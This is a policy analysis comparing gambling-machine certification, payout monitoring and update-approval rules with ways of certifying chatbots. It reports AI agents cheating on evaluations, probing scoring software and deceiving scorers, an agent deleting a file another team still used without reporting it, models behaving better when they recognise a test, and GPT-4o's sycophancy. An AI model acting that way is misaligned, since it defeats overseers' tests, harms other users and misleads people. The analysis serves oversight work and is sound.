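A sound game rarely returns exactly its designed RTP. The size of the gap depends on the game's volatility, which is the standard deviation of a single result. In the invented game, the average squared prize is 0.002 × 100² + 0.175 × 4² = 22.8. Subtracting the square of the average prize (0.9² = 0.81) leaves 21.99, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 4.7 credits.

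The typical gap between the actual and designed RTP is the standard error, which equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of plays, so halving it takes four times as many plays. With a standard deviation of 8 bets, 10,000 plays give a standard error of 8/100 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A game designed to return 90 percent could easily return 80 or 100. After 10 million plays the standard error is about 0.25 points, and after a simulation of a billion plays it is about 0.025 points.

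If a game works as designed, its measured return to player (RTP) will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the designed RTP about 95 percent of the time. The Gambling Commission's *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* uses this range for games already on sale. For a game with a standard deviation of 5.6, the range extends 4.9 percentage points either side of the designed RTP after 50,000 plays and 1.1 points after a million.

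Games of skill are harder to test, because better players win more and the pay table alone doesn't determine the return to player (RTP). Nevada requires these machines to monitor their own payouts. Every 10,000 games, the machine calculates the percentage it has paid out and compares it with the theoretical figure. If three results in a row are each more than 4 percentage points off, the machine must stop.

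Whether this rule works depends on the game's volatility. For a sound machine with a standard deviation of 8 bets, 4 points is only half a standard error. About 62 percent of its 10,000-game blocks would be off by more than 4 points, and the chance of three given blocks in a row all doing so is about 23 percent. The sound machine would therefore stop after about 85,000 games on average. With a standard deviation of 2 bets, 4 points is two standard errors, and the chance of three given blocks in a row all exceeding it is about 1 in 10,600. The rule therefore suits games with small, frequent prizes. A volatile skill game would need larger blocks or a wider margin. The Chair of the Board can waive a technical standard for good cause.

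A sound machine could also stop because a group of experts kept winning at it. Its theoretical figure is based on an assumption about who plays, and a chatbot's failure rate similarly depends on who uses it.

### How many clean conversations a certificate needs

A language model also has exact probabilities, because its weights and sampling settings determine how likely each answer to a given prompt is. But no designer chose those probabilities to meet a standard, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, and somebody would have to decide which of them were harmful.

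Mathematical proof is also impractical for most purposes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) points out that even proving that a model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. A laboratory therefore has to rely on samples.

If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A laboratory that sees no failures in *n* conversations can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. If any of them fail, it needs more.

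| Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate (95 percent confidence) | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,051,000 |

Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 1,000 failures daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A thousand wrong answers about opening hours would matter little, but a thousand dangerous answers about medicines could injure many people.

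GLI can run billions of simulated games because a computer plays each one almost instantly and the pay table determines the prize. But a person has to read and judge each conversation. At two minutes each, 300,000 conversations would take 10,000 hours.

The test would also reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, twice as good as the standard requires, would get through 300,000 conversations without a failure only 22 percent of the time. Even a model ten times better than required would fail about one time in four. If developers could retake the test, the confidence level would no longer mean much. A model exactly at the limit passes 5 percent of the time, so it would more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. A regulator would have to count every attempt, including any made at another laboratory.

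### Error bars in published evaluations

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect another. Test designers often break this assumption by running the same prompt many times. If a laboratory runs 3,000 prompts 100 times each, it has 300,000 conversations. But if each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the laboratory has learned about only 3,000 prompts, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 100,000. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. To estimate the equivalent number of independent conversations, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 conversations provide about as much information as 27,500 independent ones.

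Public safety tests are far smaller than this. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat in ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

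A test of this size can easily distinguish the best models from the worst, which is useful to a buyer. But it could not show that any model met a limit of 1 in 100,000, and the lowest rate measured was 800 times that limit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counted attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, lists 67 attempts in 475 runs by GPT-5.4 (14.1 percent) and 54 by GPT-5.5 (11.4 percent). If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 11 to 17 percent and 8.5 to 14 percent. According to the headline, GPT-5.4 cheated most often, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

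### Deciding what counts as a failure

AISI can count cheating because its tasks have written rules. It records a case when a model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan's scenarios need more judgement. Faisal reports one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

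Most chatbot conversations have no rulebook. Two doctors may disagree about whether an answer omits an essential warning. If they disagreed about 2 percent of answers, a sample of 300,000 would contain 6,000 disputed cases. Whether the model met a limit of three or four failures would then depend on which doctor marked the answers. A regulator could reduce the disagreement with a detailed scoring guide, as Pasfield proposes, but would have to write one for each use.

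Stanovsky and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, arguing that safety tests work when a causal theory connects the test to later use. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds. Deep learning has no comparable theory. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with requests such as "Can you help me build a bomb?" If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy might pass by refusing any request with that word, then answer a child who asks for "instructions" instead. They conclude that nobody can know whether a test, however large, predicts how a model will behave later.

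That conclusion is too strong. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a random sample, without a causal theory of voting. If a laboratory draws its test conversations at random from a toy's real conversations, requests about "instructions" will appear in the sample about as often as children make them. Stanovsky and colleagues make a good argument against using test questions that experts invent, and against relying on old results after users have changed their habits. But a new product has no real conversations to sample before its release. A laboratory could use conversations from an earlier version or a similar product, but it would have to assume that people will use the new one in the same way.

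### Users who look for failures

Unlike a slot machine player, who cannot make a jackpot more likely by pressing the button differently, a chatbot user can keep rephrasing a forbidden request until the model answers it. A random sample of ordinary conversations would contain few such attempts, so it would provide little evidence of how the model responds to them.

Gray Swan runs public contests to measure how often people can get models to break their rules. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3 percent for the hardest model to break to 11.4 percent for the easiest. If each attempt were independent, a person attacking the hardest model would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts.

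The attempts were not independent, though. The participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 26 percent ever succeeded, and those who did succeeded 133 times on average. Skill and persistence evidently matter a lot, and someone who finds a method that works can reuse or publish it. A standard for deliberate misuse would therefore have to specify the attackers as well as the limit, for instance that no more than 5 percent of trained testers succeed within 100 attempts each. A laboratory could measure that, but better attackers or a newly published method could make the result obsolete within weeks.

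### Conversations with a history

Gaming rules protect the independence of each draw. AGCO forbids the size of a bet, the player's style or the player's history from influencing the random source. A chatbot, however, needs its user's history to answer a follow-up question.

A laboratory can deal with this partly by treating a whole conversation, rather than each answer, as one trial. It also needs to test enough long conversations. Suppose a model fails in 1 in 10,000 very long conversations and 1 in a million others, and 2 percent of conversations are very long. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the very long ones would produce 200 failures a day and the rest 98. A laboratory that tested only short exchanges would miss about two-thirds of the failures.

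One way to handle such differences is to follow Nevada's minimum RTP, which applies to each wager available on a machine. A chatbot standard could set separate limits for long conversations, users with stored memories, or questions about medicines, so that good results in easy conversations could not hide bad ones elsewhere. Each limit would need its own sample, so ten categories with a limit of 1 in 100,000 each would require three million conversations without a failure.

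### Mistakes in grading

Paying people to read hundreds of thousands of conversations would be expensive, so laboratories use other language models to mark them. AISI used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

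False alarms are easier to correct than missed failures. If a model fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, a sample of 300,000 will contain about 3 real failures and 300 false alarms. A few people could check all the flagged conversations in a day or two.

Failures that the grader misses are harder to allow for, because nobody reviews the conversations it passes. If it misses 20 percent of failures, the laboratory needs 375,000 conversations instead of 300,000. But the laboratory has to estimate that rate by testing the grader on known failures. If the grader missed 10 of 50, its true miss rate could be over 30 percent, which would raise the requirement to about 435,000. The grader may also do worse on new kinds of failure, because the known ones are those that people have already learned to recognise.

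### Models that notice the test

Carpenter and Ezell warned that a model might behave better when tested than in use. A slot machine could contain code that does this, so reviewers look for hidden routines. A reviewer cannot find such a routine by reading a language model's weights, because they are billions of numbers without comments or labels.

Recent models have exploited tests to get higher scores. According to 茄子, every model in AISI's tests attempted to cheat in at least some runs. Some searched the internet for existing solutions or probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. The models didn't always admit breaking the rules when researchers asked, and their written reasoning didn't reveal every case. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for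 ways to deceive its automatic scorer. These cases don't show how often a chatbot recognises a safety test and hides behaviour that it would show to a customer.

Even partial recognition would weaken a certificate. If a model recognised 90 percent of test conversations and behaved perfectly in those, only 30,000 of 300,000 clean conversations would be evidence of its normal behaviour. The laboratory could claim only a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, which would allow up to 10,000 failures a day on the service with 100 million daily conversations. If the model recognised every test, testing could not establish its normal failure rate, however large the sample.

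A laboratory can compensate for a grader's known error rate by using a larger sample, but it can't work out how large a sample it needs if it doesn't know how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Before release, the best remedy is to make the test as similar to real use as possible, for example by replaying real users' messages with the same system prompt and tools. Checking randomly selected conversations after release would be more reliable still, because the model would be talking to real customers.

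### What a laboratory could certify today

A laboratory could certify a narrow chatbot if there is a written record of the correct answers. A bank's customer service bot is a good candidate because the bank's published fee list can serve as an answer key, much as a pay table does. The standard might be that the bot misstates a fee in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations about fees.

The laboratory could draw 10,000 such conversations at random from the bank's records, put the customers' questions to the new bot, and pass the bot if it made four mistakes or fewer. A bot at the limit would make ten mistakes on average and would pass about 3 percent of the time. A bot with a fifth of the permitted error rate would pass about 95 percent of the time. At two minutes per conversation, people could mark the whole sample in about 330 hours, so the laboratory would not need an automated grader. The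 method is ordinary quality control, though no published AI proposal appears to include this plan.

The certificate would have to name the deployed configuration, the source and date of the conversations, and the kind of mistake it covers. GLI similarly limits its conclusions about a random number generator to the version identified in its report. The bank could not advertise the certificate as proof that the bot was safe in general, since a bot that quoted every fee correctly might still reveal another customer's balance.

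Certification could go further wherever ordinary code restricts what the model can do. If a bot can issue refunds, the bank can cap each one at $100 in the payment software. A reviewer can then follow the code from the request to the payment, as Ontario's reviewers do from the random number to the outcome, and establish that no refund will exceed $100 whatever the model writes. The same approach works for a bot that must not open certain records or send emails outside the company.

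For general assistants, a laboratory could certify measured rates on stated tests, with error bars, so that a regulator or buyer could compare models. It could not certify that a very rare disaster will not happen. Even if the model did not detect the test, showing a rate below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million conversations without a disaster. That is three days of traffic on the largest service imagined here.

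## How updates are approved

The bank's chatbot from the previous section passed its test with one system prompt. If the bank then rewrites a line of that prompt, nobody has tested the chatbot its customers are now using. Gambling regulators have the same problem because manufacturers keep fixing faults and adding features after approval. Nevada requires advance approval for every change to a control program. Britain requires an outside test only when a change may affect fairness. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) has designed a looser arrangement that lets suppliers release some changes before a laboratory tests them.

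### Nevada: approval before every change

Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's Regulation 14, only a licensed manufacturer may modify an approved device, and only after the Chair of the Nevada Gaming Control Board has approved the change in writing. Any change to a control program needs this approval, and so do most changes to the percentage the machine keeps. New artwork and sounds usually don't need it. Replacing one component with another that already has approval doesn't count as a modification.

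The manufacturer has to submit a laboratory's results on the change. The Chair can then inspect the modified machine, as with a new device, or order a field test of up to 180 days, during which the manufacturer may not change the device again without written approval. If the Chair decides the change is large enough to make the device a new one, the manufacturer has to apply for approval from the beginning.

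The Chair can orally approve an emergency change needed to stop cheating or a malfunction. The manufacturer then has 15 days to submit a written request. The Chair can also waive minimum standards, such as the 75 percent RTP, if the repair requires it. A chatbot regulator would need a similar exception so that developers could fix dangerous faults before an official reviews an application.

### Britain: retesting what may affect fairness

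The Gambling Commission divides updates to online games into two kinds. A major update is any software change that may affect a game's fairness, including changes to the random number generator, to how its numbers map to symbols, and to the rules of the game. An approved test house must retest the game before the company releases a major update. All other updates are minor, and the company can test and release them itself.

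The Commission's examples show how much counts as major. In one, an update reduces the load on the processor by changing how the software builds its lists of symbols. The rules of the game stay the same, but the software carries them out differently, so the update needs a retest. A fix for a bonus prize that the game miscalculated in a rare situation also needs a retest, even though it brings the game into line with its published rules. New sound files for a phone's operating system and a new colour for a character's hat are minor.

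Another example is an update that fixes several small display faults, including a stake menu that one browser did not show in full. The Commission lists this update as minor but concedes that it "could easily fall into the major change definition". A company that is unsure how to classify an update should ask the laboratory that originally tested the game.

A company may do its own testing only if it follows the Gambling Commission's guidelines on development and release. Otherwise it must pay a test house to do that testing too. It must also keep a record of every update and make a licensed manager responsible for the process. An annual audit checks its decisions.

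Hundreds of games may share one server platform or random number generator. When a company updates a shared system, the Gambling Commission requires it to retest a representative sample of the games before launch, including every type and generation. The company and its test house decide the sample size.

A chatbot regulator could use the same rule when a developer updates a model that many businesses have built on. Suppose an update breaks 25 of 500 chatbots and a laboratory tests 50 of the 500, chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one broken chatbot is 93 percent. If the update breaks only five, the chance falls to 41 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a fault that affects a whole class of chatbots, but it often misses one that appears only with a few companies' unusual prompts.

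The British approach dates from September 2016. Until then, companies often had to retest minor updates before release. After a consultation, the Gambling Commission let companies test more of these updates themselves and introduced the annual audit to check how they classified updates.

The official assessment of the reform is the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling* (2017). The committee, which checks the British government's estimates of what regulation costs business, confirmed a net saving of £0.4 million a year for the 18 companies affected, or about £22,000 each. Learning the new rules cost them about £100 in total. The companies preferred one audit a year to frequent retests.

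The estimate is weak evidence for copying the reform. The committee rejected the first version as unfit for purpose, and the figures behind the final version are confidential. The estimated benefit to society equals the estimated benefit to business, £3.26 million, so the estimate includes no gain or loss to players. It cannot show whether more faulty games reached the public after 2016.

### GLI: release first, test later

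GLI, whose technical standards many regulators use as a starting point for their own, also publishes a *Change Management Program Guide*. The program suits online gambling, where a supplier may want to update its servers every few days.

The supplier sorts each change into one of three levels by likely impact. When a change requires notice, the regulator has three business days to object, and silence counts as approval. If the change goes out untested, an outside laboratory must test it within 90 days, and players may use it in the meantime. A quarterly review covers that quarter's changes, and a laboratory recertifies the whole product every year.

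Yearly recertification guards against small changes that add up. Suppose the bank's chatbot misstates a fee in 2 of every 10,000 conversations about fees, a fifth of the permitted rate, and each update makes the rate 12 percent worse. In a test of 10,000 such conversations, one update would raise the expected number of mistakes from 2 to 2.24, which nobody would notice. After 15 updates, the rate would be about 5.5 times the original and over the limit. Comparing each version with the one before would probably miss this, but a full test against the original standard would have a good chance of catching it.

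Several American states have adopted versions of the program for online gambling or sports betting. The Kentucky Horse Racing Commission's *Title 809* requires sports betting companies to follow GLI's guide when writing their procedures. The commission's successor, the Kentucky Horse Racing and Gaming Corporation, has kept that requirement. Under the Louisiana Administrative Code's *Sports Wagering Platform Change Management Program*, a company must classify every component of its platform when it first applies for certification. The state can require a full certification each year, though a company can ask for more time for hardship.

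Michigan combines this approach with Nevada's. Under the Michigan Administrative Code's *Change approval* (2020), a company normally needs the state gaming board's approval before releasing any change that affects a regulated feature of an online gambling platform. The company must also submit its procedure for judging how critical each update is.

Pennsylvania let online gambling companies deploy changes through release notes, and in 2024 it added further checks. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Industry Guidance 2024-01* (2024) requires a laboratory to recertify each platform and game server every year. Companies must also file a quarterly log with the date, author and description of every change. An AI company could keep a similar log with very little effort, and a regulator could use it to see what had changed and whom to ask about it.

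### A year of changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain 23 entries from 12 September 2025 to 18 August 2026. Four concern the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Another four announce the retirement of old models, and five concern models for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The other ten describe 12 changes to the models or settings behind ChatGPT, because one entry covers changes on three dates.

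The notes omit the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, an Urdu version of its general product notes, dates the GPT-5.5 launch to 23 April 2026. Adding the three launches gives 15 changes, or about one every three weeks: seven new models, four updates to existing models, three changes to models' reasoning time and one new system prompt. The real number is probably higher, because OpenAI decides which changes to publish.

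Under Nevada's rule, OpenAI would have needed written approval for all 15 changes, since each could affect the model's answers. Retiring a model might not have needed approval, because Nevada lets a manufacturer replace one approved component with another. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, for example, it moved existing conversations to newer models.

The British rule would have required outside tests for the seven new models and for an update in October 2025 that changed how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress. Other updates are harder to classify, such as a seemingly harmless change in March 2026 that OpenAI made to GPT-5.3 Instant so that it used fewer teasing phrases like "You'll never believe".

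GLI's program would hardly have slowed OpenAI down, but the laboratory would have struggled to keep up. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, so a laboratory that took the full 90 days would have finished its report on 1 June. By then OpenAI had updated that model, launched GPT-5.5 and updated GPT-5.5 Instant. The report would have covered a version that OpenAI had replaced 11 weeks earlier.

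Repeated testing would also take a lot of work. Marking the 10,000 conversations in the bank's test takes about 330 hours, so retesting one chatbot for one kind of mistake 15 times a year would take nearly 5,000 hours.

None of these rules deals well with a change that the company doesn't know it has made. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened two of its thinking-time settings and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended, which it restored on 4 February. OpenAI could not have asked permission for the accidental change, but a daily check of the settings against a certified signature could have revealed it.

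### Six changes to a bank's chatbot

No published proposal appears to sort chatbot updates by these three gaming models. The table sorts updates to the bank's chatbot this way. The chatbot's certificate limits how often it misstates a fee, and in the British column an update is major if it may increase that error rate.

| Change | Nevada | Britain | GLI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Written approval, perhaps as a new device | Retest | Highest level |
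| Fine-tune (further training on the bank's own conversations) | Written approval | Retest | Highest level |
| System prompt edit | Written approval | Retest in nearly every case | Middle or highest level |
| Filter change | Written approval | Retest if the filter blocks less | Middle level if it blocks more, highest if it blocks less |
| New tool, such as one that issues refunds | Written approval, perhaps as a new device | Retest, with an added standard for refunds | Highest level |
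| Serving upgrade | Written approval | Retest | Middle or highest level |

The British rule lets a company release an update without an outside test if the update cannot affect fairness. A slot machine's programmer can often show this by tracing the code. If an update changes the colour of a hat, for example, the programmer can show that the colour is never an input to the reel map. The bank cannot do the same for its system prompt, because even an instruction to greet customers by name could change an answer about overdraft fees. That effect is unlikely, but the rule requires an outside test for any update that *may* affect fairness.

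Changes to the filter are easier to classify. A filter that only blocks draft answers can't make the model misstate a fee, so a stricter version should not produce more wrong answers, but a looser one could let through wrong answers that the old filter stopped. The certificate would also need a standard for how often the bot answers, because a filter could avoid every fee error by blocking every answer.

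A new tool may create risks that the original test did not cover. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI gave its products for workplaces and programmers a plugin that analyses a business's connected data, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. If the bank's bot is later allowed to issue refunds, its old score on fees doesn't show whether it refunds the right customer.

Serving software can corrupt a model's answers, as Anthropic found in 2025. The serving upgrade therefore carries a risk, although it looks the most harmless because the bank only wants to save money on computers. It closely resembles the British example of the overloaded processor.

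Some updates clearly need no test. In October 2026 OpenAI let people switch between two ChatGPT accounts on their phones, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Each account keeps its own chats and memory, so the feature should not affect what the model writes. Few changes to the deployed configuration are as easy to exempt, so a regulator that applied the British definition of a major update literally would end up with a system close to Nevada's.

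### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of these changes may be harmless in practice, but a company's own staff can fail to recognise the exceptions. OpenAI's staff failed to do so in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

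OpenAI had tested the new version on standard sets of questions about mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, mainly to see whether the model would help malicious users, but also to cover questions about suicide and health. Experts on its staff spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one.

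The standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no score to support this because OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Under a rule that judged each change separately, a company could have honestly called each one minor. A regulator should therefore require the company to classify the combined release.

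An outside laboratory might also have passed the new version if its standard covered only, for example, dangerous answers about medicines. But OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so a laboratory that tested the model against that document would have had a reason to look for it. The British rule on doubtful cases might also have helped. When OpenAI's experts felt that something was off, the rule would have required the company to consult a laboratory that had no interest in how much users liked the new version.

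OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rule requiring three business days' notice, with no emergency exception, would have delayed the Sunday edit until at least Wednesday. Under Nevada's rules, the Chair could have approved it orally that night. A regulator could also let companies return to the last certified version at any time, since that version would already have been approved.

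Six weeks later, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing the update. OpenAI had meant only to improve the length of the model's answers, which sounds even more like a minor update than a change in personality does. But its automatic monitoring found that more content was being flagged.

### The Grok update of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, xAI edited Grok's public system prompt. The new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

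In *Update on where has @grok been* (2025), xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, rather than the public edit. xAI said the change accidentally added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was already following. The public edit had seemed a likely cause. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can quickly alter a model's behaviour without a full update.

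xAI's engineers experimented with the added instructions and found three that had caused the trouble. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and another to reply like a human and be engaging. The third told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so a hateful post could produce a hateful reply. The instructions remained in use for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

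xAI says it normally tests a new language model on its own and then tests it again together with Grok's system prompt and tools. The faulty update did not touch the language model, and xAI does not say whether the upstream code went through the same tests. A certificate covering only the weights would have remained valid throughout the incident.

The British rule would have classed the update as major if xAI's engineers had realised it could change the prompt. But they did not intend it to add any instructions, and a company that doesn't foresee a side effect will classify the change as minor in good faith. This is a serious weakness in any rule that relies on the supplier's judgement, including GLI's program.

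A regulator could reduce that weakness with a mechanical check. Before releasing any change to the surrounding software, the company would run sample conversations through the old and new versions and compare the full text that reached the model. If the text differed in any unplanned way, the company would have to treat the update as major. This check would probably have caught the Grok fault within minutes. It would not have caught the GPT-4o fault, which came from new training rather than new instructions.

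### Planning changes in advance

The European Union and the United States already have rules for changes to some AI products. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between general-purpose models and AI systems for particular high-risk uses, such as hiring. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The main test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

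If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company modifying the model would have to use more than 10²⁵. Few fine-tunes come close, and editing a system prompt uses no training at all. The rule is easy to apply, but it measures the size of a change rather than its effect, so it would be a poor way to choose which updates need a new safety test. The rule also leaves the original developer's duties in place, so OpenAI could not have used it to escape responsibility for its own update to GPT-4o.

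The Act's test for high-risk systems is closer to Britain's. A provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count.

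The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of planned changes further for medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law and guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. GLI's program gives a supplier more freedom, because the supplier itself classifies changes that nobody foresaw when the regulator approved the supplier's procedure.

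A plan of this kind would suit the bank's chatbot. The regulator could let the bank edit the prompt or upgrade the serving software as long as the changed bot made no more than four mistakes on 10,000 newly drawn customer questions about fees. A program could mark most of the answers against the fee list, so the bank could release an update within a day or two. The bank would have to record every attempt at the test.

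General assistants are harder to cover, because the plan has to define bad results in advance. Even if OpenAI had written a careful plan for training GPT-4o on user ratings, with limits on dangerous advice and wrong answers, the April update might still have met every limit, because the company did not yet measure sycophancy before releases.

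## What field tests, audits and live monitoring catch

Some faults show up only after release, as GPT-4o's flattery did. Gambling regulators expect the same of slot machines, even though a laboratory has already read the code and calculated the odds. Nevada can try a new machine in a casino before giving final approval. Britain requires companies to keep checking their online games' payouts for as long as people play them.

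### Nevada's trials in casinos

A Nevada field test places one or more machines in a licensed casino for up to 180 days. It gives the regulator's staff a chance to find problems the laboratory missed and lets the manufacturer see how players react, according to *A fast track for new gaming devices in Nevada* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's Regulation 14, the manufacturer may not change the machine during a field test without written approval, since the results would otherwise come from several different machines. Casino and manufacturer staff may not play it. The Chair of the Nevada Gaming Control Board can end the test for any reasonable cause, and the machine stays out of use while the Commission considers any objection.

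In 2016, Nevada introduced New Innovation Beta, a faster route for novel products that allows a trial of up to 270 days. The casino must tell players that the machine is on trial and not yet final. The Chair considers whether a machine can determine and display results accurately and handle payments correctly before admitting it. The Chair can extend either kind of trial of a new machine by 90 days while the final decision is pending.

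Many devices don't go through a field test. Since 2023 the Chair of the Nevada Gaming Control Board has presumed that a device doesn't need one if at least ten units have run for 30 days in a place with similar standards, according to the Board's *Gaming Device Field Test Considerations* (2023). If players made 5,000 bets a day on each of ten units, that would produce 1.5 million plays. For a game with a standard deviation of 8 bets per play, the standard error of the measured payout rate would be about 0.65 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a payout 3 points too low but not one half a point too low. A jackpot with odds of 1 in 10 million would have only a 14 percent chance of appearing. Field tests are therefore best at finding faults that occur in ordinary play, such as a screen that freezes or a banknote that the device fails to credit.

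The Chair can revoke a machine's approval if the machine records transactions inaccurately or if the manufacturer reports that it no longer complies. Manufacturers must report non-compliance within three business days. After a revocation, the manufacturer has 20 days to ask the full Board for a review and can later take the case to the Commission and the courts, but the revocation stays in force throughout.

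A casino that loses one machine still has many others, but a business whose chatbot suddenly lost its approval might have no customer service. A regulator could prevent this by letting the provider return to its last certified version, as the provider might after a faulty update.

### Comparing actual and designed payback

British companies calculate a game's actual return to player (RTP) by dividing the prizes it has paid by the money players have bet. In an example from the Gambling Commission, a game designed to return 91.68 percent takes £1,200,000 in bets and pays £1,085,000 in prizes, an actual RTP of 90.42 percent. With 400,000 bets and a standard deviation of 5.6, the normal range is about 1.7 percentage points either side of the designed figure, so the game passes.

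The Commission suggests calculating RTP every day over the last 30 days of play, and perhaps over the last 90 days as well. A longer period gives a more precise result but can hide an error that a recent update introduced. Suppose this game has a million plays a month and an update cuts its RTP by 10 points. The 30-day figure would fall by only a third of a point each day and would usually take three or four days to leave its normal range of 1.1 points. A one-day figure would have a normal range of 6 points and would probably reveal the fault on the first day, but it would miss a much smaller fault that the 30-day figure could eventually reveal.

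A sound game still fails one check in 20, so the Commission treats several failures in a row as stronger evidence of a fault than a single failure. But when checks run daily, two successive 30-day figures share 29 days of play, so a second failure adds little evidence.

Companies must also make sure that averages don't hide faults. The Commission has seen errors that existed only in the mobile version of a game. Suppose 100,000 of a game's million monthly plays are on phones, and the phone version pays 6 points too little. The overall RTP drops by 0.6 points, which is within the normal range. If the phone version is measured separately, the 6-point shortfall is well outside its own range of 3.5 points. The Commission also recommends separate figures for different stakes and for bonus features where combining them could hide a fault.

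Companies must also investigate complaints, especially when a game attracts more than usual. The Gambling Commission doesn't let a company answer a player who distrusts a game by pointing to its test results, because "errors can evade testing".

According to the Gambling Commission's *Remote game and/or software payment faults*, a company that confirms a payout fault must take the game down until it has fixed and retested it. It must also report the fault within five working days and explain how internal and external testing missed it. Small faults must be reported too, because several of them may point to a weakness at the company or its test house. The Commission expects the company to repay the players. If the fault cut the RTP by half a percentage point while players bet £2 million, the company owes them £10,000. If it cannot repay them, the money should go to a gambling charity.

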